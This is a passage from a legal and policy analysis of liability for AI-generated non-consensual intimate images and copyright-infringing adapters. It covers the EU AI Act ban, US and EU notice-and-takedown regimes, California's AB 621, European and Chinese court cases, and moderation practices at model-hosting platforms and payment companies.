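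Where the ban does cover an open release, corrective measures need only be reasonable in light of how the provider distributes the system, so a developer does not have to recall copies it cannot reach. Switching off a bundled filter is probably too easy to count as "significant technical modification", so a developer should not rely on that filter alone. Retraining the model probably does count. Loading a ready-made adapter falls between the two, and the text does not settle whether it counts. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

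The ban largely does not cover Platform C. "Placing on the market" means making a system available for the first time, which the uploader normally does, and the Act does not change the separate liability rules for online hosts. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which place a link to an undressing tool beside a politician's biography or portrait. They recommend extending the ban to such pages and to the misuse of open-weight models, and giving hosts, app stores and payment companies their own duties.

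Which regulator enforces the ban depends partly on who made the system. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a corporate group built on its own general-purpose model and systems embedded in the largest platforms, including Grok on X. National authorities supervise most of the others, including the small undressing sites. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular of these sites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the ban, but many such sites operate from outside the EU, where a fine is hard to collect.

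Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new prohibition when it had not yet enforced its existing rules against X. She has a point about X, which already had a duty to assess risks when Grok began generating undressed images of people. But that duty applies only to the largest platforms, so it could not have covered a small app like B's.

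## Notice and takedown

Unlike safeguards, notice and takedown starts after someone has made a wrongful picture. A victim tells a service where a picture or file is, and the service must remove it or, under some laws, lose a legal protection. The service does not have to search for wrongful material, but after a notice it cannot claim that nobody told it. Lawmakers designed the procedure for material that people upload, so it suits platform C, which hosts adapters, better than a company whose own model makes the picture.

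### The copyright procedure

Congress created the best-known version in 1998. Section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code protects four kinds of service from paying damages for users' copyright infringement: those that carry data, those that keep temporary copies to speed up delivery, those that store users' material, and search tools. C falls under storage. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls this a "grand bargain" because services receive protection in exchange for cooperating with copyright owners.

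Suppose someone uploads a drawing copied from the cartoon studio's film to C.

1. C must already have named an agent to receive complaints, both on its website and in the Copyright Office's directory. It must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances, and reasonably carry it out.
2. The studio sends the agent a signed notice that identifies the work and the drawing, explains where to find the drawing and gives contact details. The studio states that it believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised, and swears that it may act for the owner.
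3. C removes the drawing "expeditiously", a word that the statute does not convert into hours or days, and promptly tells the uploader.
4. The uploader can send a counter-notice, swearing to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. It must include a name, address and telephone number, and consent to being sued in a federal court.
5. C forwards the counter-notice to the studio and restores the drawing 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless the studio has sued the uploader by then.

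If the studio sends a vague complaint, saying only that C is full of the studio's characters, a court must ignore it when deciding what C knew. C does not have to monitor its site, but it can lose protection without receiving a notice if it sees obvious infringement and leaves it up. It can also lose protection by profiting directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control, or by neglecting its policy on repeat infringers. The US Supreme Court noted that the internet provider Cox had no safe harbour in Sony's suit because an earlier decision had ruled it out for the period in dispute.

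The studio can also ask a court clerk for a subpoena that requires C to identify the uploader. A copyright owner who wants to sue an anonymous user may find the subpoena more useful than the removal.

### Why the procedure suits uploads better than generators

An adapter is a file that a user uploads, and a notice can identify it by its address. Courts disagree about whether model weights can contain a copy of a protected work, but the studio's notice may also target material that is "the subject of infringing activity". That wording gives C a reason to remove an Elsa adapter without deciding whether its weights contain a copy.

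Section 512 fits much less well when student D types "Elsa" and developer A's model draws her. The section covers infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user". D gave the direction, but the alleged infringement is the drawing of the picture, which happens before anyone stores it. The studio also cannot identify the picture in a notice, because it cannot see inside D's account. Even if the studio learns of the picture and A deletes it, D can ask for another a minute later.

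The condition about control and profit is another obstacle. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit held that a host does not have the necessary control just because it can delete files. A company that trained the model and can change what the model draws probably has more control over those images than YouTube had over its users' videos.

Some services both generate and store pictures. If deployer B's app lets users publish their pictures in a gallery, the gallery may qualify as storage even though the generator does not. Midjourney's argument that the film studios should have sent it takedown requests is reasonable for pictures on its public pages, but it does not apply to the complaint that its model keeps producing new ones.

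### Reasons to comply after *Cox*

Since *Cox*, hosts need the safe harbour much less. Justice Sotomayor observed in a footnote that it was not meant to help with the two remaining kinds of contributory claim, because it requires a company to have a policy against infringement and reasonably carry it out. A company that promotes piracy will rarely have such a policy.

C still has reasons to answer notices. Its servers copy and display files, so a copyright owner may sue it for direct infringement, and lower courts have not settled how *Cox* applies to hosts. Deleting a file takes a few minutes, while wilful infringement of 100 works could cost C up to $15 million. Section 512 also protects C against the uploader's claims if C removes the file in good faith and follows the counter-notice procedure. The section helps less against vicarious liability, because a host that can control the infringement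 and profits from it loses the protection, and the test for vicarious liability is similar.

By contrast, the safe harbour probably never covered the output of A's model, so *Cox* removed a risk for A, and A gains no protection by answering notices. A's main reason to act on the studio's complaint is now that a court might treat the output as A's own copy.

### The Take It Down Act

The classmate can use the copyright procedure only if she owns the copyright in the photograph. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives her another route. She or someone she authorises sends the platform a signed request identifying the image and its location, stating a good-faith belief that it is non-consensual, and giving contact details. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". A platform can break the law by ignoring her request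 even if she could never have sued it over the image.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty, including against non-profit organisations. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC (2026). The classmate can report a platform to the FTC, but the removal provisions give her no right to sue the platform for compensation.

Enforcement began on 19 May 2026, after the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. The next day the FTC warned 12 companies that offer undressing tools. The agency was still inviting complaints in September, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and does not appear to have brought a penalty case under the Act by early December. Prosecutors have moved faster under the Act's separate ban on publishing such images. Inside Privacy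 reports one conviction and two arrests. In June the Justice Department seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) identifies two arguments that platforms might raise. The removal rules mention "intimate visual depictions" but not "digital forgeries", so a platform could argue that the rules cover only real photographs. This argument looks weak because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, and the FTC's guide for businesses treats AI-made images as covered. A platform could also argue that Section 230 still protects it. The Act does not address this, so a court would have to reconcile the two laws.

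### Whether a private image generator is covered

The duty falls on a "covered platform", which must serve the public. In addition, either it "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content" or its regular business is to "publish, curate, host, or make available" non-consensual intimate images. In *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) think the definition applies to each service separately, so a company's public gallery could be covered even if its main business is something else.

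Suppose B's ordinary photo editor makes a sexual image of the classmate and shows it only to D. The editor is probably outside the Act, because it is not a forum (nobody else can see what D makes) and B is not in the business of supplying such images.

An app sold for undressing people probably meets the second condition, since B makes the image available by giving it to a customer. The FTC's staff may share this view. In *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), the FTC's letter to the 12 companies, they wrote that they had "reason to believe" each recipient ran a covered platform and had failed to comply. They did not say which of the two conditions they had in mind, and the letter was not a formal finding.

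Even if the Act covers the app, the classmate may have no image to ask it to remove. The duty applies to images "published on" the platform, and the Act does not define publishing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the word ordinarily involves making something known to the public, although one court applied it more broadly, to Twitter's direct messages. A picture that only D can open does not seem published, and the classmate would have to say where to find a picture she has never seen. For a private undressing app, compliance could mean little more than providing a complaint form that few victims can use. Once D posts the picture on a social network, the classmate can send her request to that network.

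### The EU Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, one procedure covers every kind of illegal content, from pirated drawings to intimate images. Article 6 resembles the American safe harbour. A host is not liable for what users store if it does not know the material is illegal, and acts promptly once it does.

Article 16 requires every host, however small, to let anyone report illegal content electronically. The person reporting explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact location, states a good-faith belief that the report is accurate, and usually gives a name and email address. The notice gives the host knowledge of the illegal content only if a careful host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. A notice about a fake nude of the classmate, with her statement that she never agreed to it, should normally pass that test, but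 one about a birthday card that may be a lawful parody might not.

Hosts must decide on notices promptly and carefully, but they have no fixed deadline. If they remove content, they must tell the uploader why, and larger platforms must also offer an internal appeal. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had made it needlessly difficult to report illegal content.

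The broad scope helps C's critics only where another law makes an adapter illegal, because the Digital Services Act does not define what is illegal. Article 6 protects the storage of information provided by a user, so it fits image generators about as poorly as section 512 does.

### California's AB 621

California lets victims send notices to the businesses behind an undressing site. AB 621 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Section 1708.86 of the California Civil Code*, and covers services whose primary purpose is making sexual deepfakes. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis explains that the law presumes the operator knew the person shown had not consented, unless the operator produces her express written consent. She does not have to notify the operator first.

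Notice matters for the operator's suppliers, such as a cloud company, a payment processor or a developer that sells access to its model. The classmate or a public prosecutor sends the supplier evidence that its customer runs an unlawful deepfake service. Under California's *AB621*, if the supplier does not take all necessary steps to stop serving that customer within 30 days, the law presumes that it acted knowingly or recklessly, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Statutory damages can reach $50,000, or $250,000 if the violation was malicious.

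Suppose A supplies the model behind B's undressing app, and the classmate sends A the evidence on 1 March. If A is still answering B's requests on 1 April, the classmate benefits from the presumption. This is close to the copyright rule rejected in *Cox*, but much narrower, because A would cut off a business with few lawful customers rather than a whole household.

If B runs an open-weight model on its own servers, A has no service to cut off. The classmate must then turn to B's cloud and payment companies, but she may not know who they are. Hosts may also invoke Section 230, which still applies, according to PolicyRisk's *AB 621*.

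No decision under the new notice rule appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Government lawyers had already made some progress without it. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports that one operator had accepted a permanent injunction and agreed to pay $100,000. By February 2026 the city had sued the operators of 22 undressing services (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025) describes letters in which attorneys general urged search and payment companies to act. AB 621 adds a deadline and a financial risk to such requests.

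### What a notice can remove

The same complaint can achieve very different things depending on its target.

| Target | Who can act | How fast | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One posted picture | The site that hosts it | 48 hours for intimate images under the US Act; "expeditiously" for copyright | Saved copies, reposts and the means of making another |
| An account | B or C, or A if it deals with the user directly | At once, though rarely by a fixed deadline | Files already shared, and the chance to open a new account |
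| An adapter | C | Minutes once C decides; no fixed US deadline | Downloaded copies and reposts |
| An undressing app | B, its cloud and payment companies, or A if it runs the model | 30 days for suppliers under AB 621 | Rival apps, and any open-weight model B has kept |
| Base weights already downloaded | Only the people who hold copies | A can stop its own distribution at once | Every existing copy |

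The 48-hour rule does not cover adapters, even one made solely to produce sexual images of the classmate, because a file of parameters is not a visual depiction. In the United States, she may have to rely on C's own rules to have the adapter removed.

Base weights are the hardest to withdraw. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft released its language model WizardLM 2 and promptly deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. People had already downloaded and reshared it under a licence that Microsoft could not revoke. If a developer cannot undo its own release within days, a victim's notice will not undo it months later.

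### An adapter that spreads faster than the notices

Suppose an adapter of the classmate appears on C. She needs two days to find each copy, and each site takes another 48 hours to remove it. While a copy is online, someone reposts it elsewhere every two days. Each copy therefore lasts four days and leads to two more.

If two new copies appear as each old one comes down, one copy is online for the first four days, then two, four, eight and sixteen for four days each. After 20 days, the classmate has had 31 copies removed, and 32 are online. If people download each copy five times a day, they have also downloaded 620 copies from pages that have since been removed.

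In reality, interest would fade and some sites would refuse the file. But faster removal alone would not solve her problem. If every site deleted the adapter the moment she complained, each copy would still be online for the two days she needs to find it. That is long enough for one repost, so the number of copies would stay level. To reduce it, someone has to find copies faster than she can.

### Keeping copies down

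A stay-down duty requires a service to stop removed material from coming back. Section 512 imposes no such duty, and the Take It Down Act imposes only a partial one, because platforms must look for known identical copies when they receive a request. The FTC's guide suggests going further by using hashes, short codes calculated from a file, to recognise a removed picture if someone uploads it again. It also suggests sharing the hashes with StopNCII.org, or with a similar service for images of minors, so that other companies can block the same picture.

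An exact hash changes if someone alters a single pixel. Other kinds of hash still match after cropping and compression, but they also produce more false matches. Adapters are harder to match because a few more minutes of training can change the numbers throughout the file without changing the face in the pictures it generates. C could test each new adapter by generating pictures and comparing them with the classmate's face, but that takes computing power and requires C to hold her biometric data.

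Matching also ignores context, since a still from a film may be piracy on one page and part of a review on another. EU copyright law nevertheless requires many large sharing platforms to make best efforts to keep out works that owners have reported. The EU's Court of Justice upheld that rule in 2022 after a challenge by Poland, but ruled out filters that cannot adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. Context matters less for the classmate's picture, because an identical copy of a fake nude rarely has a lawful use, so stay-down duties are easier to justify for intimate images than for cartoon characters.

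### Wrongful removal

People can also use notices to silence others. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". A platform that wrongly keeps an image up risks a penalty of up to $53,088. Even a 1 percent chance of paying that amount is an expected loss of about $531, while deleting one user's picture costs the platform almost nothing. The platform therefore has good reason to delete reported images without checking them first, even when a politician objects to a newsworthy photograph or a former partner reports an adult performer's own work.

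The Act requires a removal request to include a signature and a good-faith statement, and it shields platforms from liability for a removal only where unlawful publication is apparent from the circumstances. These limits may not help much in practice, because users rarely win claims against platforms for deleting their posts.

Copyright law has stronger remedies for wrongful notices, at least in theory. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice must pay the damages it causes. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2016), a case about a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, the Ninth Circuit held that owners must consider fair use before sending a notice. But owners who sincerely and mistakenly believe that a use is not fair are not liable, so careless owners usually escape liability. An uploader can send a counter-notice, but lawful material still stays offline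 for at least two weeks, and the uploader must give a name and address to the person complaining.

Congress had a good reason not to copy the counter-notice into the Take It Down Act. If D could restore the classmate's picture by signing a form, the procedure would be useless to her. But she would lose nothing if the platform had to tell the uploader why it removed the picture and review any challenge while the picture stayed offline. The EU already requires larger platforms to do this, and these steps would correct some of the mistakes that worry Miers.

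### When one picture does the harm

Notice works best against harm that builds up slowly. If C removes an Elsa adapter after a week, the studio may lose a few licence fees, but it keeps most of the character's value. But most of the harm to the classmate can happen in the ten minutes after D sends the picture to a group chat. Delay does more harm when there are many images. A platform has 48 hours to remove an image, and at the rate researchers estimated for Grok in January, users would post about 547,000 sexualised images in that time.

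The EU's Court of Justice faced this problem in *Russmedia* (2025). Someone had posted a false advertisement on a Romanian marketplace, with a woman's photographs and telephone number, saying she offered sexual services. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The court held that data protection law required the marketplace to identify advertisements containing such sensitive information before publishing them, and to check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. The marketplace could not use the EU's liability protection for hosts to avoid that duty. It is unsettled how far the ruling extends beyond marketplaces, but it could apply to a platform that publishes adapters for generating sexual images of named people.

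Minnesota intervenes even earlier by prohibiting nudification technology itself. xAI has sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) is unsympathetic to the company but describes the law as very badly drafted. Banning the tool avoids waiting for a complaint, but legislators then have to distinguish an undressing app from a photo editor that someone can misuse. An overbroad definition would suppress lawful pictures that no one has complained about.

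## Platforms that host models and adapters

Platform C, which stores adapters, can use the legal protections for hosts only while it legally counts as a host. Storing an adapter of the classmate plainly qualifies. But C may also recommend the adapter on its front page, pay its uploader, or run it on its own servers for users who lack a suitable computer. Each of these activities makes it harder for C to claim that it only stores other people's files.

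### Storing, recommending, paying and running

In the EU, a host loses its exemption from liability if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the stored material, as the law firm De Bandt explains. C keeps the exemption if it stores files, even if it adds categories and a search box. Cowper-Coles and Mountain (2026) note in *The hosting defence* that the EU's Court of Justice allows a service to categorise and index uploads to make them easier to find.

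A host takes on more legal risk when it recommends adapters. In June 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on Coyote, a French company whose driving app passes on users' warnings about roadside police checks. An operator can lose the exemption even when users supply the information. According to the court's press release, *Information society services* (2026), an operator controls information if its algorithm determines under what conditions, how and in what order of priority the service passes it on, and an operator with that control cannot use the exemption. If C lists adapters by upload date, it is probably still neutral. If its software picks "trending" adapters to keep visitors on the site, C looks much more like Coyote.

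Nearly every large site ranks uploads in this way, so a literal reading would leave few neutral hosts. That reading is also hard to reconcile with *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), in which the same court suggested that a service could curate uploads automatically and stay neutral. Cowper-Coles and Mountain think the newer case law narrows the defence. National courts may try to limit that case law, for example to services that turn users' reports into a product of their own. If C loses the exemption, it loses a defence, but the classmate must still prove a wrong under national law for C to be liable.

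Paying uploaders can also end C's neutrality, because a business usually looks at what it is paying for. The Court of Justice considered this in *AGCOM*, a case about commercial partnerships with the makers of video channels. According to Cowper-Coles and Mountain, the court ruled that a platform learns what a channel's videos essentially contain if it reviews the channel's main theme, its most viewed or newest videos and their metadata before signing a partnership. The platform can then no longer claim to be a mere intermediary, even if it used software for the review and was checking that the creator followed the rules.

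Suppose C offers popular uploaders a share of its subscription income, and its staff look through one uploader's most downloaded adapters before signing. If one of those adapters has the classmate's name and the tag "sexy", C can hardly claim later that it didn't know about it. Awkwardly, this rule means C might be safer if it paid all popular uploaders without checking their adapters.

Tips between users involve no such review. Civitai, the adapter platform, lets users tip one another in a virtual currency called Buzz, which costs a dollar per thousand. Hawkins and colleagues found that models tagged "Celebrity" had received almost 1.5 million Buzz, or about $1,500. That is roughly one cent per hundred downloads, so money is unlikely to have motivated most uploaders. Civitai's "bounties", introduced in 2023, are harder to defend as neutral because users could offer a reward for a model of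 a particular real person.

C's position changes most when it runs the adapter itself. If student D types a request on C's website and C's servers load the adapter and generate the picture, C is a deployer as well as a host, and the hosting exemption fits it as poorly as it fits other image generators. C can also read D's request and refuse it, which it can't do when D downloads the files and runs them elsewhere.

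### Russmedia and personal data

Russmedia, the Romanian marketplace, had removed the false advertisement quickly enough to satisfy the usual rules for hosts, but the victim's case succeeded at the Court of Justice under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR's main duties fall on a "controller", meaning anyone who decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. The court regarded Russmedia as a controller alongside the advertiser, even though Russmedia had not written the advertisement and did not share its purpose.

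The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) gives the reasons in a digest of its December 2025 judgments. Russmedia's terms allowed it to copy and modify advertisements and pass them on to its partners, so it published the advertisements partly for its own commercial purposes. It also decided how to present and classify them and how long they ran. Accepting anonymous advertisements made it easier to publish someone's data without their consent.

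Many platforms do the same things. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, observes that the court seemed to list these features as alternatives, so any one of them might be enough. A controller must check sensitive advertisements before publication and take security measures against other sites copying them, though it is not automatically liable if another site does. The court said, without explaining why, that these checks are not "general monitoring", which EU law forbids governments to impose on hosts. Woods finds this puzzling, because a service may have to scan everything to find the sensitive items.

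The court's reasoning about Russmedia's terms is open to criticism. The Advocate General, who advises the court, had wanted to look at what the company actually did and ignore powers it never used (Verfassungsblog, 2025). A standard clause copied from another website is weak evidence of a commercial purpose. The court's other reasons are stronger, because a marketplace does choose its layout and whether to accept anonymous customers. *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (Keller, 2026) warns that the decision gives platforms a reason to remove far more lawful speech.

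Russmedia's case arose under an older directive that expressly excluded data protection. The Digital Services Act, which replaced the directive's rules on hosts, states only that it is "without prejudice" to the GDPR. The law firm Linklaters thinks courts will probably reach the same result under the new wording and could extend it to ordinary posts. Woods thinks this is unclear.

Whether an adapter platform must check an upload before publishing it depends largely on how the uploader describes it. C sorts files into categories and often accepts uploads under pseudonyms, so it may well be a controller of the classmate's name and sample pictures. But the duty to check applied in the advertisement case because the advertisement contained "sensitive" data, a false claim about the victim's sex life. An adapter described as producing nude pictures of the classmate probably contains sensitive data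 too. One described as producing "realistic portraits" of her may not, even if D can use it in the same way, so an uploader could avoid the check by choosing an innocent description.

### The Ultraman and Medusa cases

Two Chinese courts have reached opposite conclusions about what an adapter platform owes copyright owners. In the first case, Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology ran a website where users could train adapters and generate pictures. Some users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and trained adapters to draw him. The site displayed these on its home page, under "Recommendations" and "IP Works", and let other users apply or download them. According to the law firm CMS, the company that held the rights sued for RMB 300,000 in February 2024.

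The Hangzhou Internet Court found no evidence that the platform had infringed directly, and said that it did not necessarily have to check users' training pictures in advance. The platform could be liable for helping its users only if it was at fault. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* sets out the four factors that the court weighed:

1. **The service and its income.** The provider of an open-source model supplies a general foundation. The platform had adapted such models to particular uses, dealt directly with users and earned membership fees, and it rewarded users for publishing their adapters. The court therefore expected it to understand what people were doing on its site.
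2. **The fame of the work and the obviousness of the infringement.** Ultraman is well known, and his picture appeared on the adapters' covers.
3. **The likely consequences.** The output of a general model is fairly random, but an adapter draws the same character reliably. This made the results easier for the platform to recognise and prevent, and other users could reuse the adapter again and again.
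4. **Precautions.** The platform's terms said that it would not review uploads. After the lawsuit began, it blocked the material and started checking for infringement, which showed that it could have done so earlier.

On 25 September 2024 the court ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and adapters and to pay RMB 30,000 (about $4,200), a tenth of the claim. It refused to order the deletion of other material uploaded by users. The rights holder appealed because it also wanted a finding of unfair competition, but the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024. According to Hogan Lovells' account of the appeal, the platform's measures had counted against it in the first court because they came late, but on appeal they helped show that it was not seeking an unfair advantage.

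The second case concerned Medusa, a character from the Chinese fantasy series *Fights Break Sphere*. A user named Li trained a Medusa adapter and published it, along with pictures and short videos, for commercial purposes. On 3 November 2025, the Shanghai Jinshan District People's Court held Li liable for copying the character and distributing it online, but did not hold the platform liable. *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company* summarizes the decision and its grounds.

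| | Hangzhou: Ultraman | Shanghai: Medusa |
|---|---|---|
| Who was liable | The platform | The user |
| Terms of use | Said the platform would not review uploads | Included clauses protecting intellectual property |
| Complaints | No clear evidence of a prominent complaint channel | Complaint and review procedures in place |
| Response | Blocked material after the lawsuit began | Removed adapters promptly, updated its screening and forwarded the owner's notices |
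| Promotion | Home page and "Recommendations" | None mentioned in the published summaries |

The outcomes seem to have differed mainly because of what the platforms did about infringement. Shuimu argued that it too had a takedown procedure, so the outcome probably depended on whether owners could find the procedure and whether it worked before anyone sued. The characters and the technology explain little of the difference. Both cases involved an adapter that reproduced a recognisable character, so the court in Shanghai could also have found the consequences foreseeable.

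Promotion may also have mattered, because a platform would struggle to plead ignorance of an adapter that appears under "Recommendations" on its own home page. *China Trends and Developments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Medusa judgment is not public, so it is hard to tell whether the Shanghai platform had promoted the adapter too. The Shanghai case also included a user who could be ordered to pay, whereas the Hangzhou claim was against the platform alone.

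The contrast with the open-source provider makes practical sense because the platform could see Ultraman on the cover of each adapter, while a developer that had only released a base model could not. But no such developer was a defendant, so the remark does not settle when one might be liable. A platform that generates pictures without a user's adapter may face greater legal risk. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an image service directly liable and awarded RMB 10,000, reasoning that the service's system had generated pictures of Ultraman autonomously in response to users' requests.

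### Why a model is harder to judge than a picture

A moderator can often see what is wrong with a picture, but has to run a model to see what it produces, and then sees only the outputs they asked for. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) explain that a model raises two problems at once, because it contains content and is also a tool.

The content is hard to list. Researchers have shown that GPT-J, an open language model, memorised at least 1 percent of its training data. A model can also produce material found in no single training file, such as a singer's voice performing a new song or a biography compiled from scattered facts. C rarely has the training data, and could not predict all of these combinations even if it did.

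C can judge the tool by what its uploader intended, how people have used it, or what they could do with it. Gorwa and Veale compare these approaches to legal rules based on intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intent is the easiest to judge because C can read the title and description, but some uploaders use coded terms to hide that a model produces a particular person's likeness. Use is harder to discover because most of it happens on other people's computers. If C judged models by what people could do with them, it would reject almost every capable image model.

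British law takes the last approach for one kind of material. Its ban on indecent images of children covers data "capable of conversion" into a realistic computer-made image, and Gorwa and Veale think that some generative models would qualify. They ask whether the ban would cover only a model bundled with a suitable prompt or any model with the latent ability to produce such images. If a court chose the broader reading, hosting many ordinary models could become a crime.

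Complaints about models are also harder to prove. Gorwa and Veale suggest standard "evidence packs" that would tell people what information a platform needs before it acts. This would work well for the cartoon studio, which can run an adapter and send C the results. But to show what the adapter does, the classmate would have to make more sexual images of herself or ask someone else to. If she were a child, making those images could itself be a crime. A fairer procedure would let her rely on the adapter's name, its samples and her statement that she never agreed to it.

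### How Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai have responded

Gorwa and Veale's case studies run mainly from 2018 to 2023, when the platforms were still working out their rules. Hugging Face, the largest general marketplace for models, had no policy on models in 2022, when a YouTuber uploaded a language model called GPT-4chan. He had trained it on posts from a notoriously hateful message board, then used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face's chief executive first suggested leaving the file available but disabling the tools for running it on the site. Staff later blocked all access because they could find no way to limit it to research.

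By mid-2023 Hugging Face's policy took account of a model's origin, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. The company also lets developers require users to accept terms and share contact details before downloading a model, and it has removed models for breaking licence terms.

GitHub, a site for sharing software, faced similar disputes earlier. In 2018 it required people to log in before downloading a popular face-swapping program, but it dropped the requirement the following year. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images from photographs of women, but other copies were still on the site in late 2023. GitHub later banned projects designed or promoted for making non-consensual intimate images.

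GitHub has also resisted some complaints. In 2020 the US recording industry asked it to remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos. GitHub complied, then took legal advice, restored the program and set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest similar requests. A small adapter platform could hardly afford to do that.

Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation and terms that its staff said they had copied from standard ones. By mid-2023 it had banned suggestive pictures of real people. Human moderators were to review new pictures from any model labelled by its uploader as depicting a real person, but uploaders who meant harm could leave the label off. The company was less accommodating to artists, and when an illustrator complained about a model that imitated his style, it announced a contest for the best imitation.

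All three platforms have often made a model harder to use, for example by adding a login page or disabling its demonstration, instead of removing it. This makes sense for a model with real research uses, because it deters casual users and leaves the file available to experts. It does little to stop someone like D, who is willing to create an account and download an adapter.

### The Oxford count and the pressure on Civitai

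Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute tested these policies from outside in their 2025 study. Besides counting the models that Civitai's users had tagged "Celebrity", they collected 15,349 of the more popular versions of two image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged from each version's name and description whether the uploader meant it to depict an identifiable person, and for ethical reasons they did not run any of the models.

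Researchers classified 2,081 models as deepfake models, 1,884 of them on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face, and 96 percent depicted women. The number of models depicting celebrities rose quickly, with almost 2,400 new uploads to Civitai in December 2024. The count leaves out rarely downloaded models, those with disguised names and any that people shared privately, so the total is higher. It measures how many models were available, not how many sexual images people made with them.

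The two platforms failed in different ways. Hugging Face's rules prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, so its problem was enforcement. Civitai's rules mainly covered the pictures visitors could see, so an uploader could comply by showing a clothed sample. Civitai was stricter about children. Hawkins and colleagues found no model there for realistic pictures of minors, and the company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images. They take this as a sign that active enforcement can work, although nobody knows how many such models got through under innocent names.

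Civitai then changed its policy under pressure from payment companies, after complaints had failed. In May 2025 it lost its card processor, which did not want to serve a site that allowed AI-generated sexual images. Within days Civitai banned all models and pictures of real people, including clothed ones, and said that prospective payment partners required it. The ban closed the gap the Oxford researchers had found, but in July the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

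### App stores, cloud providers and payment firms

Companies that provide services to apps and platforms can often stop them faster than a court can. An app store reviews deployer B's app before listing it, and can later remove it or block updates. Google's store bans apps that claim to undress people. But a store has no power over B's website or over weights that people download elsewhere. A cloud provider can shut down the servers that run B's model or store C's files. A payment firm can cut off B's income. This matters most to a business that charges for each picture, and hardly affects a free site run by volunteers.

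Gorwa and Veale expect governments and campaigners to use these companies as "chokepoints" against platforms that refuse to moderate, as they have against extremist websites. Such a platform could survive by moving to the Tor network, which hides where a site is hosted, but casual users would find it much less convenient.

The main objection is that these companies know little about models. A payment firm sees a customer's business type and transactions, while a cloud provider sees how much computing power B uses and ordinarily has no reason to inspect the pictures. Neither can easily tell whether an adapter is for parody or abuse. They are likely to judge by category, and a category such as "adult AI images" includes lawful work by consenting adults. Civitai's processor objected to sexual images in general, not just nonconsensual ones.

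Their sanctions are also blunt. C can delete one adapter, but a cloud provider that suspends C's account takes down every file on the site. Because a few companies process most card payments, a business that they refuse may not find another processor. If C deletes an adapter after a threat from a payment firm, the uploader will probably never learn that the firm was involved, and has no obvious way to challenge its decision.

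These objections are weaker when the evidence concerns a whole business. A payment firm can see that B advertises an undressing service without understanding image models, and California's AB 621 relies on such evidence. C is a harder case because most of its adapters may be lawful. A supplier could reasonably ask C to keep a working complaint procedure and leave decisions about particular adapters to C, which can at least see their names and sample pictures.

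## Modifying a model and passing duties on by contract

Every adapter on platform C modifies developer A's model, and a business that modifies a model enough may take over its maker's legal duties. Deployer B can usually build on A's model only by accepting A's terms, which may require B to do things that the law would otherwise leave to A or to nobody.

### Changing a system under the AI Act

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act determines when someone else replaces the original provider of a system. It covers only high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. In the July 2026 version of the Act that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a business becomes the new provider if it does any of three things:

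- It puts its own name or trade mark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system. A change is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system's compliance, and it affects that compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.
- It gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

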